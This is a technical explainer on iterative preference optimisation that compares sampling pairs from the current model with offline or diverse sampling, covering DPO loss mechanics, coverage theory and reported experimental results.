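# Exploration in iterative preference optimisation: sampling close to the current model or sampling diverse pairs

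## How iterative preference optimisation collects its pairs

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. This stage usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Iterative preference optimisation repeats the stage in rounds. After each round, the partly trained model generates new responses, the judge compares them, and the next round trains the model on those comparisons.

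Developers who train in rounds must decide where the responses come from. Sampling from the current model gives pairs that contain the mistakes it makes now. If developers look for more varied responses instead, the two responses in a pair tend to differ more in quality, and occasionally one is a good answer that the model would almost never write. Understanding the drawbacks of each choice requires some detail about the training loss and the sampling loop.

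Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, where a language model is called a policy. The policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, gives the probability of each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

### From a comparison to a loss

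A comparison yields only a verdict, so training needs some assumption about how verdicts relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

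The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their reward scores. Two equally good responses each win half the time, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *The Importance of Online Data* that this assumption rules out circular preferences, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

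Developers do not want the highest reward at any price. The scores come from imperfect judges, and a model that chases them too hard can leave the region where they are accurate. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model as supervised fine-tuning left it:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

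The KL divergence measures how far one policy's distribution is from another's. Here it is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from $\pi$. The coefficient $\beta$, which some papers write as $\eta$ or $\gamma$, sets how strongly divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is penalised.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

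The ideal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by an exponential of the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to sum to one. A small $\beta$ makes the ideal policy very sensitive to reward. A reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse by about 148 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but by only 1.6 when $\beta$ is 1.

The formula is awkward to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Earlier pipelines instead trained a separate model of the reward and then ran reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round both steps. They rearranged the solution to express the reward through the policy:

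$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is something a computer can evaluate for any pair. For a policy $\pi_\theta$, define the log-ratio of a response as

$$h_\theta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

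which is positive if the policy writes the response more often than the reference model does. Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The implicit margin of the policy is then

$$m_\theta = \beta\,\big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

It is the difference in quality that the policy itself implies. The loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on one pair is $-\log \sigma(m_\theta)$, the usual loss for predicting a binary label, and its gradient is

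$$-\beta\, \sigma(-m_\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

A training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ scales this update. It is close to 1 when the policy ranks the rejected response far above the chosen one, and close to 0 when it ranks the chosen response far above the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

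For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log-ratio to the reference is +3 for the chosen response and −2 for the rejected one. The policy then writes the chosen response about 20 times as often as the reference model does, and the rejected response about a seventh as often. The implicit margin is 0.1 × (3 − (−2)) = 0.5, so the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47, and the gradient weight is σ(−0.5), or about 0.38. At the start of training, when the policy and reference are identical, the margin is 0, the loss is 0.69 and the weight is 0.5. The odds of the chosen response relative to the rejected one have therefore grown by a factor of about 148, while the pair keeps about three quarters of its original gradient weight.

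If the judge had picked the other response, the margin would be −0.5, the loss about 0.97 and the weight 0.62. If the judge compares the same two responses many times, the opposing updates cancel out exactly when the first response wins 62% of the comparisons, and the policy stops changing on this pair. This is the win rate that Bradley-Terry assigns to a reward gap of 0.5.

### One round, step by step

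The loss does not specify where the two responses come from. In the original outline, Rafailov and colleagues sampled both from the reference model, had people label them and trained once on the labelled pairs. They also wanted to reuse public datasets, whose responses often came from other models.

Iterative preference optimisation samples new responses in each round. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a full recipe built on Llama-3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. The recipe splits 60,000 prompts evenly over three rounds. In each round, the current model (the policy at the start of the round) generates 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, half at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. A higher temperature makes the choice of each token more random. Elsewhere, the paper gives the number of responses per prompt as 8.

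A reward model, which is a network trained on earlier comparisons, then labels each candidate with a score. Dong and colleagues pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and drop the prompt if the two are the same. They then run DPO for two passes over all the pairs collected so far, with $\beta$ at 0.1, and start the next round from the resulting model.

Their model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 10.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 22.5% after ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset and 31.3% after the three rounds. In this benchmark, a strong language model compares answers with those of a baseline model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons won after a correction for length. The absolute numbers call for some caution, since the same final model reached 37.2% under another configuration of the benchmark's judge.

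Recipes differ in which data they keep from round to round. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, with new human preference labels collected in each. Meta trained the reward model on all available labels but used only the latest batches for DPO. It also discarded pairs whose two responses the annotators found similar.

Few groups can pay for human labels in every round, so most experiments use a reward model or an AI judge instead. An AI judge is a general language model that receives the prompt and both candidates. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) prompts the judge to write out its reasoning about the two candidates, then to answer which is better, "1" or "2". The normalised probabilities of those two tokens form the label, which can therefore express a degree of preference.

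Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, run each comparison in both orders and average the scores, because the position of a response can bias the judge. They also point out that reward models have a weakness in this role, because they are trained on an older policy's responses but have to score those of a policy that keeps changing.

### Offline, iterative and online training

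In offline training, the pairs are fixed before training starts. In iterative training, the current model generates a large batch of pairs, developers train it on that batch, and the updated model then generates the next batch. In fully online training, each update uses pairs that the latest model has just generated. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes online DPO with one new pair per update, but batches are larger in practice, and Guo and colleagues used 128.

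Offline and online training are two ends of a scale set by how often the model that writes the responses is updated. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept one copy of the model for writing responses and another for training, and copied the trained weights to the writing copy after every $s$ updates. Training is fully online when $s = 1$ and offline when the writing copy keeps its starting weights throughout. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used a reward model to pick the best and worst responses to everyday user prompts.

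| Training | Updates between copies ($s$) | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | never copied | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 81.6% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 78.7% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 83.1% |

On mathematics problems with checkable answers, the pattern was similar but the gaps were smaller. Accuracy on the Math500 test rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO, to 58.9% with $s = 100$ and to 58.7% with $s = 1$. The offline pairs also came from the model under training, but from its starting weights, so most of the difference seems to come from how fresh the responses are. Lanchantin and colleagues kept the reference model fixed in some configurations and updated it in others, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Still, generating responses with weights ten or even a hundred updates old appears to do little harm, which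 helps iterative training, where large batches are more efficient to generate.

"Online" and "on-policy" are often used as synonyms, but *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. Training is online if new data keep arriving. Responses are on-policy if the current model wrote them and off-policy otherwise. A loop that collects fresh responses from another model in every round is therefore online but off-policy. A dataset that the model wrote before its first update is on-policy for that update and gradually becomes off-policy afterwards. Batched methods are not quite fully online or fully on-policy, which is why *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls them only partially online.

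### Close to which model?

"Sampling close to the model" is ambiguous because every round involves two models. The current model generates the responses, and the reference model supplies the denominator of each log-ratio in the loss. They usually start the first round as the same network, then diverge as training updates the current model.

The current model can move far from the reference model during training. Dong and colleagues cite a 2022 training run at Anthropic in which the average ratio between a response's probability under the trained policy and under the initial one exceeded $e^{25}$, or roughly 70 billion. By then, a typical response from the reference model may be one that the current model never produces. Guo and colleagues distinguish two shifts. The first already exists when training begins, between the policy that generated the dataset and the fine-tuned starting model.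 The second grows during training as the current model moves away from its starting point. Fine-tuning on the dataset's own responses before DPO reduces the first shift but not the second.

Developers also choose whether to update the reference model during training. Dong and colleagues start each round from the last round's weights but keep the fine-tuned model as the reference throughout. The greedy online procedure in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) also computes every update relative to the original reference. By contrast, *Humanline* (2025) describes online alignment as a loop in which developers periodically reset the reference to the current policy.

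Resetting the reference to the latest model after each round means the penalty still limits each step but keeps the policy less close to the original model. Suppose each round reaches its ideal solution exactly. The first round multiplies the original probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, the second multiplies them by the same factor again, and after $t$ rounds the policy equals the one that a single round with coefficient $\beta/t$ would have given. Three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ are then equivalent to one round at about 0.033. Real training stops well short of the ideal solution, but the effect should be in the same direction.

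In what follows, "close" means close to the current model unless the text names the reference.

### Coverage and the two margins

Coverage describes how well the responses that a policy samples represent those that the ideal policy would write. Song and colleagues make this exact with a ratio. If $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the data and $\pi$ the policy of interest, they look for a constant $C$ such that

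$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y.$$

A constant near 1 means the data resemble what $\pi$ would write. A constant of 1,000 means a response can be up to 1,000 times rarer in the data than under $\pi$. Global coverage requires a single constant $C$ that holds for all policies. This is a severe requirement, because every response must then have probability at least $1/C$ under $\mu$. Local coverage requires the constant to hold only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that offline DPO needs global coverage to guarantee that it reaches the ideal policy, while local coverage is enough for reinforcement learning that samples from the policy during training.

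The maximum ratio is a pessimistic measure because a single odd response can make it very large. Kim and colleagues use a less strict definition. They represent each response as a vector of features and check whether the sampled responses vary in every direction in which the ideal policy's responses vary. They also treat coverage as changing each round, because the policy that generates the data changes.

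Coverage is a property of a sampling policy, while a single pair can be described by two margins. The implicit margin, defined above, comes from the policy's probabilities. The reward margin is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. A large reward margin suggests that the label is reliable, and a small or negative implicit margin means that the policy has not yet learned it. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) includes the factor $\beta$ in the implicit margin, as here. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) leaves it out, which rescales the margins without changing their order.

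Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between implicit margins and external reward margins on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Some pairs with high implicit margins had strongly negative margins under the external reward model. Implicit margins from models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, however, agreed closely with each other. Small models may make the same errors, so the disagreement does not necessarily mean that the reward model is wrong. But describing a pair as having a large margin is incomplete without specifying which margin is meant.

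### An answer that appears once in a thousand samples

Suppose a prompt has one excellent answer and many ordinary ones, and the starting model writes the excellent answer, in any wording, once in a thousand samples. The excellent answer has reward 1, every ordinary answer has reward 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. By the closed-form solution, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the excellent answer by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so it writes that answer 96% of the time. The starting model's coverage constant for that policy is about 960.

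Two samples from the starting model include the excellent answer 0.2% of the time, and sixteen samples include it 1.6% of the time. An even chance of seeing it once requires nearly 700 samples. In a recipe that visits each prompt in only one round, the judge will almost certainly compare only ordinary answers. Because real ordinary answers differ, the model can still learn from these comparisons which of its habitual mistakes to drop. The comparisons may also help the excellent answer indirectly, if it shares features with the ordinary answers that win, but no label favours it directly. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration, in which new responses come only from the randomness of the current model.

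Developers could get the excellent answer from another source, for example a stronger model or a second sampling policy meant to write informative responses. They could also add an exploration bonus to the loss, which favours responses the model has rarely tried. Such deliberate exploration can produce the missing comparison, but many unusual responses are bad in ways the current model's responses never are, and a label that rejects one of them only lowers a probability that was already close to zero. The judge may also be less reliable on text unlike anything it has scored before.

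How much the missing answer matters depends on $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 1, the ideal policy would write the excellent answer only 0.27% of the time, so a developer who never found it would lose almost nothing. The case for exploration is strongest when $\beta$ is small, because the weak penalty lets the model move far from its reference.

Which source of pairs works better also seems to depend on the model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports two-round experiments with Llama-3, Zephyr and Phi-2 in which the relative value of on-policy and off-policy responses differed between models. The paper's proposed explanation is that alignment has two stages, and that a model gains more from diverse pairs in the first and from high-quality pairs in the second. Results from three models are weak evidence that alignment generally follows these stages, but they are enough to show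 that neither source of pairs is better for every model.

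## Why pairs sampled near the current model teach more

A comparison matters more when the current model often writes both responses in the pair, because learning which one is preferred then changes what users see. If the model almost never writes either response, a training step of the same size can leave its behaviour unchanged.

A toy policy illustrates this. Suppose it stores one adjustable score, a logit, for each complete response, and writes each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. A DPO step then raises the logit of the chosen response, lowers that of the rejected one by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged. If that amount is 0.5 and the policy wrote each of the two responses 30% of the time before the step, it now writes the chosen one 46% of the time and the rejected one 17%. If it wrote each once in a million samples, the new rates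 are about 1.6 and 0.6 in a million, which is too small a change to notice.

The loss does not correct for this. The gradient weight $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ depends on how far the two responses' probabilities have moved relative to the reference model, not on their absolute size. A pair of responses that the model never writes starts with a weight of 0.5, like any other pair, and takes up just as much training.

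In real networks, responses share parameters instead of each having its own logit, so what the model learns from one response carries over to similar ones. This is why offline training works at all. But sharing also means that a training step can lower the probability of both responses in a pair and still reduce the loss, which depends only on how likely they are relative to each other. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses both start at 10%, and training takes them to 5% and 1%. The loss has fallen because the chosen response is now five times as likely as the rejected one. Yet 14 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses, which may not be in the dataset and could be better or worse than the original two. An offline learner gets no labels on these responses, whereas an on-policy learner will probably sample them in the next round, because they are now more likely,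 and the judge will compare them.

For the same reason, a fixed dataset becomes less useful during training. Once the model stops making the mistakes that appear in the data, the labels don't cover the mistakes it still makes.

### Early comparisons

Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, both offline and online. The offline version learned from human preferences in an existing dataset. The online version sampled two responses from the current model at each step and had a larger model, PaLM 2-L, choose between them. The tasks were summarising forum posts, giving helpful answers and avoiding harmful ones. Besides DPO, they tested IPO and SLiC on the summaries. IPO pulls the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target, while SLiC stops increasing that difference once it passes a threshold. Human raters then compared the models.

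| Task and loss | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, DPO | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness, DPO | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness, DPO | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |
| Summaries, IPO | 64.8% | 31.5% | 3.7% |
| Summaries, SLiC | 71.4% | 27.0% | 1.6% |

The training curves for summarisation fit the idea that fixed data become less useful as training continues. With Gemini Pro as the judge, offline DPO improved at first and then dropped sharply around step 3,500, which Guo and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Online DPO kept improving and overtook it after about 4,000 steps.

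Part of the gap may come from the labeller rather than the source of the responses, since humans labelled the offline pairs and PaLM 2-L labelled the online ones. The online version also trained on far more distinct pairs. At 128 per step, it had used about half a million by step 4,000, while the offline version reused the same dataset.

A four-way comparison of summaries suggests that fresh sampling was only part of the reason online DPO did well. Raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, and two reinforcement-learning baselines 3% and 6%. Both baselines also sample from the current model during training, but unlike online DPO, they first train a separate reward model on a fixed set of comparisons.

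Dong and colleagues' main result is even harder to attribute to a single cause. Iterative DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 31.3%, against 22.5% for offline DPO. Both runs started from the same fine-tuned model, and the offline run then made one pass over Nectar, a public preference dataset. The iterative run differed in its prompts, responses, labels, choice of pairs and length of training, and any of these could account for some of the 8.8-point gap.

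An ablation by Dong and colleagues shows how much the labeller alone can matter. When they replaced their reward model with UltraRM-13B, the iterative recipe reached only 20.7%, slightly below the offline baseline. Iterative training with a poorly suited reward model can therefore do worse than offline training on a decent dataset, at least on this benchmark. On Arena-Hard, which has more demanding prompts, the UltraRM version still beat the offline baseline, 24.3 to 22.4.

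### Holding the preference data fixed

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) removed most of these differences in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters, used it to relabel four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, and treated its labels as the truth. The offline learner trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online learner, they trained a smaller preference model with 770 million parameters on the same pairs, then used it to label responses sampled from the current policy.

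Both learners therefore used the same preference information. The online learner's labels were only the smaller model's predictions, extrapolated from data that the offline learner also had. An online learner's advantage is easy to understand in ordinary reinforcement learning, where it receives the true reward for whatever it tries, but it was not obvious that it would have an advantage here.

Tang and colleagues trained both policies with IPO and compared them at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Both kinds of training improve the policy at first and then damage it as it starts to exploit errors in its training signal, so a comparison at a single step could measure one policy before its peak and the other after it. The online policy generally did better at the same divergence, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summarisation and helpfulness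 than for the other two. The tuning favoured the offline policy, because they tried a range of learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths for it but used one setting throughout for the online policy.

The comparison did not equalise computation, and online training uses more of it for sampling and for the extra preference model. The policies had only 770 million parameters. The evaluation used training prompts, so the experiment does not show how large the gap would be on new prompts.

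Tang and colleagues tested whether online training does better because its data are more varied, since the policy produces many different responses as it changes. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a fresh copy of the starting model on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from numerical noise. When the model was trained on the same pairs in random order, most of the online advantage disappeared on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, general chat, the result was much closer to that of the online run.

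The order seems to matter because it determines how far each pair is from the model when the model trains on it. Light shuffling did no harm, and performance fell only as the shuffling increased. This is consistent with Lanchantin and colleagues, who found that responses from weights several updates old work about as well as responses from the current weights.

Another possibility was that the offline responses were not good enough. To test this, Tang and colleagues sampled both responses of every pair from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and had the 11-billion-parameter model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly, and the resulting policy was much worse than the one that had generated the pairs.

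Some pairs contain two good responses that the starting model rarely writes. The label indicates which is slightly better, but the contrast between them gives the model little reason to write responses of that kind. Supervised fine-tuning on the same text would push the model towards both. Tang and colleagues add that the standard theory predicts an improvement over the policy that wrote the data. They conjecture that this prediction fails because the theory assumes that policy gives every response some probability. The only change to the dataset that reliably helped was generating responses close to the starting policy, which amounts to copying the first stage of an online run.

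The online policies wrote better responses than the offline policies, even though they were worse at judging responses. When used to classify the original pairs, the offline policies picked the better response 60% to 70% of the time, while the online policies did so less than 50% of the time. Among the offline runs, accuracy on the pairs had little correlation with the quality of the responses the policies wrote. A low preference loss on a fixed dataset is therefore poor evidence that a model has improved.

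In all the runs, the probability of the dataset's chosen responses fell during training, most clearly in the offline runs. This is the hazard described above, where the gap widens while both probabilities fall. Tang and colleagues note that Tajwar and colleagues saw milder falls in another 2024 paper, where they recommend "suboptimal, on-policy data" for preference training.

### Why coverage can improve by itself

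These experiments give no rate at which on-policy sampling should help. Kim and colleagues derive one for a simplified model. They describe each response by a fixed vector of $d$ features, $\phi(x,y)$, and consider policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\theta^\top \phi(x,y)\big).$$

The starting model has $\theta = 0$, and the ideal policy has some unknown $\theta^*$ at most $R$ away. Learning the ideal policy means estimating $\theta^*$.

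A comparison between two responses gives information about $\theta^*$ only along the direction in which their features differ. If one feature captures whether an answer cites its sources, and the sampled answers never do, then no number of labels will show how much citations are worth. Coverage measures the worst such gap. Let $V(\pi)$ be the covariance matrix of the features under policy $\pi$, which records how much the sampled responses vary in each direction. The coverage constant of a sampling policy $\pi$ is the smallest $C$ for which

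$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C \cdot V(\pi).$$

The ideal policy's responses vary at most $C$ times as much as the sampled ones in any direction. If $C$ is 1,000, then in some direction a thousand sampled pairs may carry only about as much information as one pair from the ideal policy.

Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage constant among all policies within distance $r$ of the ideal policy. It is 1 at $r = 0$ and grows with $r$, to at most $e^{2r}$. So a policy that moves towards the ideal policy also becomes a better source of data about it. This effect, called the coverage improvement principle, requires no exploration bonus or second sampling policy.

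One round works as follows. Suppose the current policy is within distance $r_k$ of the target and writes $n$ pairs. DPO on these pairs gives a new estimate, and with high probability its distance from the target is at most $r_{k+1}$, where

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx \frac{R^2\, C(r_k)}{n}$$

if $\beta$ is of the order of $1/R$ and one drops constants, logarithms and the dependence on the number of features. The region that contains the target has shrunk. Every policy within the new distance has better coverage in the worst case, so the next batch is more informative and the region shrinks again.

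Take $R = 5$ and a starting constant of 1,000, and assume that $C(r)$ grows exponentially between these two points. With 2,500 pairs per round, the formula gives:

| Round | Distance before | Coverage constant | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 79 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 3.4 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.3 | 0.11 |

Most of the coverage problem is gone after two rounds. By the fourth, the sampled responses are nearly as informative as those of the ideal policy, and the batch size determines how low the error can go.

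### How much slower offline learning is

An offline learner never gets these improvements, because all its pairs come from the starting model. Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound for it. In the worst case, to bring the distance from $\theta^*$ down to $\varepsilon$, any method that uses only labelled pairs from the starting model needs

$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C(R)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

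where $\gtrsim$ means "at least, up to a constant". No change to the loss can get round this, because the limit comes from the information in the pairs. The proof uses a single prompt and a starting model that puts most of its probability on very few responses, while the ideal policy is close to uniform. Nearly every pair then compares the wrong responses.

The bound applies to sampling from the starting model. If the pairs come from another source, that source's coverage constant replaces $C(R)$. Offline data from a source that covers the ideal policy well could be adequate, and Kim and colleagues design a sampler that mixes such data with on-policy responses.

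For on-policy DPO with $K$ rounds of $n$ pairs each, their convergence theorem gives, under the same simplifications as before,

$$\|\hat\theta_K - \theta^*\|^2 \lesssim \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{n},\; R^2 \eta^{2K}\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller $\eta$ requires larger batches. The second term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The first is the ordinary statistical error of one batch, and the coverage constant does not appear in it. Coverage enters only as a threshold: each batch must contain at least about $C(R)$ pairs. The total number of pairs needed is then

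$$n_{\text{on-policy}} \lesssim \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C(R)\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

With a coverage constant of 1,000, a radius of 5 and a target error of 0.1, offline learning needs 1,000/0.01 = 100,000 pairs. On-policy learning needs the larger of the formula's two terms, which are 25/0.01 = 2,500 and 1,000 × ln 50, or about 3,900. It therefore needs about 3,900 pairs, roughly a twenty-fifth as many as offline learning.

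The figure of 3,900 is somewhat optimistic, because it counts the rounds in only one of the two terms. If all batches are the same size, each needs 2,500 pairs, and about four rounds bring the total to 9,800. Unequal batches can recover the difference. Kim and colleagues show that the middle batches can be small if coverage improves quickly enough. The first batch must be large because coverage is still poor, and the last must be large for precision. In the example, these two need about 1,000 and 2,500 pairs. By contrast, the recipe of Dong and colleagues gives every round the same number of prompts.

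These figures are orders of magnitude, too rough for planning a labelling budget. The on-policy bound drops a constant of about 2,800 when $\beta = 1/R$, not counting the factors for the number of features. The comparison also sets an upper bound for one method against a lower bound for the other, so the true ratio in a given problem could differ a lot from 25. As the target error shrinks, the $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ term eventually dominates, and the ratio levels off at $C(R)/R^2$, which is 40 in the example. The case for on-policy sampling is therefore strongest when the starting model covers the ideal policy badly.

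### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards. If the judge has systematic errors, the policy converges to the judge's preferences instead. The proof also assumes that the ideal policy belongs to the family of policies above. The features in that family stay fixed during training, but in a real network they change. Kim and colleagues can allow for an ideal policy outside the family, but this adds an error that more data will not remove.

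Two further conditions concern coverage. The ideal policy's responses must vary in every feature direction, since otherwise some components of $\theta^*$ would be impossible to learn. Also, $\sqrt{C(r)}$ must be a convex or nearly convex function of distance. This second condition is mild, because one can replace $C(r)$ with the bound $e^{2r}$, though this requires larger batches.

The requirement on the first batch is more serious. The theorem gives no guarantee until the learner has roughly $C(R)$ pairs, and this number can grow exponentially as $\beta$ falls. On-policy sampling improves coverage quickly once the initial coverage is good enough, but it does not help the learner first find responses that the starting model almost never writes.

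The shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues also fits the theory imperfectly. In the theoretical algorithm, each round finds the exact minimum of its loss, so the order of the pairs within a batch cannot matter. An exact learner should therefore learn about as much from a shuffled pool of all the online pairs, which includes the informative late ones, as from the original sequence. On three datasets, the real networks learned less from the shuffled pool. So part of the practical advantage seems to come from gradient training itself, and from whether a pair arrives while the model still writes responses like it. The toy policy at the start of this section shows that effect, which the coverage theorem leaves out.

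### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Kim and colleagues tested the prediction on the same summarisation task as Guo and colleagues, using a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy. The same 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia reward model labelled the pairs in both arms, so the arms did not differ in labeller. The on-policy arm generated two new summaries per prompt in each of five rounds. The off-policy arm made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Averaged over five runs, on-policy DPO improved quickly, while off-policy DPO levelled off early and got worse after the first pass.

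The on-policy arm still ended up training on five times as many distinct labelled pairs as the other arm. A third arm, trained on five separate batches all sampled from the starting model, would have shown how much of the gain came from using responses from the updated model and how much came from having more pairs.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat, with prompts from UltraFeedback. Besides DPO, they tried methods that fit the policy's implicit margin to the difference between two reward-model scores, which avoids the noise of a win-or-lose label. In theory, the error of these methods falls as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, down to a floor set by the reward model's errors. The starting model's length-controlled win rate was 32.0%.

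| Method | Off-policy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% | – | – |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.9% | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 43.6% | 42.9% |
| REBEL with calibrated rewards | – | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 44.1% |

The off-policy column gives results after three passes for the first two methods and five for REBEL. For DPO, one on-policy round did worse than three off-policy passes, and on-policy training did better only from the second round. This roughly fits the theory, since the first on-policy batch comes from the starting model.

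REBEL resets its reference model after every round, so its effective penalty keeps weakening, and in the ideal case the policy eventually collapses onto the single highest-scoring response. Kim and colleagues predicted that REBEL's results would decline, and they did after round 3. The calibrated version, which subtracts part of the reward the policy has already learned, kept improving. But the differences are around one point, and the REBEL runs also changed $\beta$ between rounds, so these results only modestly support the explanation.

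Off-policy DPO still did better on some tests. After three passes, it scored 65.6% on ARC, a set of school science questions, against 64.5% for on-policy DPO. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it scored 57.2% against 55.5%.

The 4-point gap for DPO is far smaller than the 30-point gap that Lanchantin and colleagues found in 2025 between offline and fully online training, on the same benchmark and also with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The two experiments differ in the prompts, the number of candidates per prompt, the reward model and how often the sampling weights changed, and any of these could contribute to the discrepancy. On-policy training did better in both experiments, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the setup, and for some models off-policy responses work better.

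## Where sampling only from the current model fails

The convergence theorem for on-policy DPO gives no guarantee unless each batch is large enough to make up for the starting model's poor coverage. Xie and colleagues show that this obstacle is real by giving an example where online DPO misses the better of two responses for a number of rounds that grows exponentially as $\beta$ falls.

### Two responses, one of them rare

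The example has one prompt and two possible responses, a better one with reward 1 and a worse one with reward 1/2. The reference model writes the better response with probability

$$\varepsilon = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{8\beta}\right).$$

This makes the better response rare but well worth learning. A policy that always writes it has a KL divergence of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ from the reference model, so its penalty is $\beta \log(1/\varepsilon) = 1/8$ for any $\beta$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the policy's reward is almost 1/2 higher than the reference model's. At $\beta = 0.05$, the ideal policy writes the better response more than 99.9% of the time, compared with about 8% for the reference model.

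Online DPO starts from the reference model, samples one pair per round and refits the policy to all the pairs so far. Xie and colleagues prove that, with constant probability, every policy it produces falls at least 1/8 short of the best achievable value of the objective $J$ for as long as the number of rounds $T$ satisfies

$$T \le \frac{1}{2}\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{8\beta}\right).$$

The proof relies on pairs of identical responses. In any round, both samples are the worse response with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^2$. The judge can still name a winner, but the two log-ratios in the implicit margin are equal, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$ for every policy. A dataset of such pairs gives no reason to leave the reference model, so the next pair comes from the same distribution as the last one and the argument repeats. The chance that every pair over $1/(2\varepsilon)$ rounds consists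 of two copies of the worse response is about 37%.

All policies tie in this situation, and the proof breaks the tie in favour of the reference model. This seems to match real training, because the DPO gradient on two identical responses is zero, so the network's weights would not change.

| $\beta$ | How often the reference model writes the better response | Rounds covered by the bound |
|---|---|---|
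| 0.05 | 8.2% | 6 |
| 0.03 | 1.6% | 32 |
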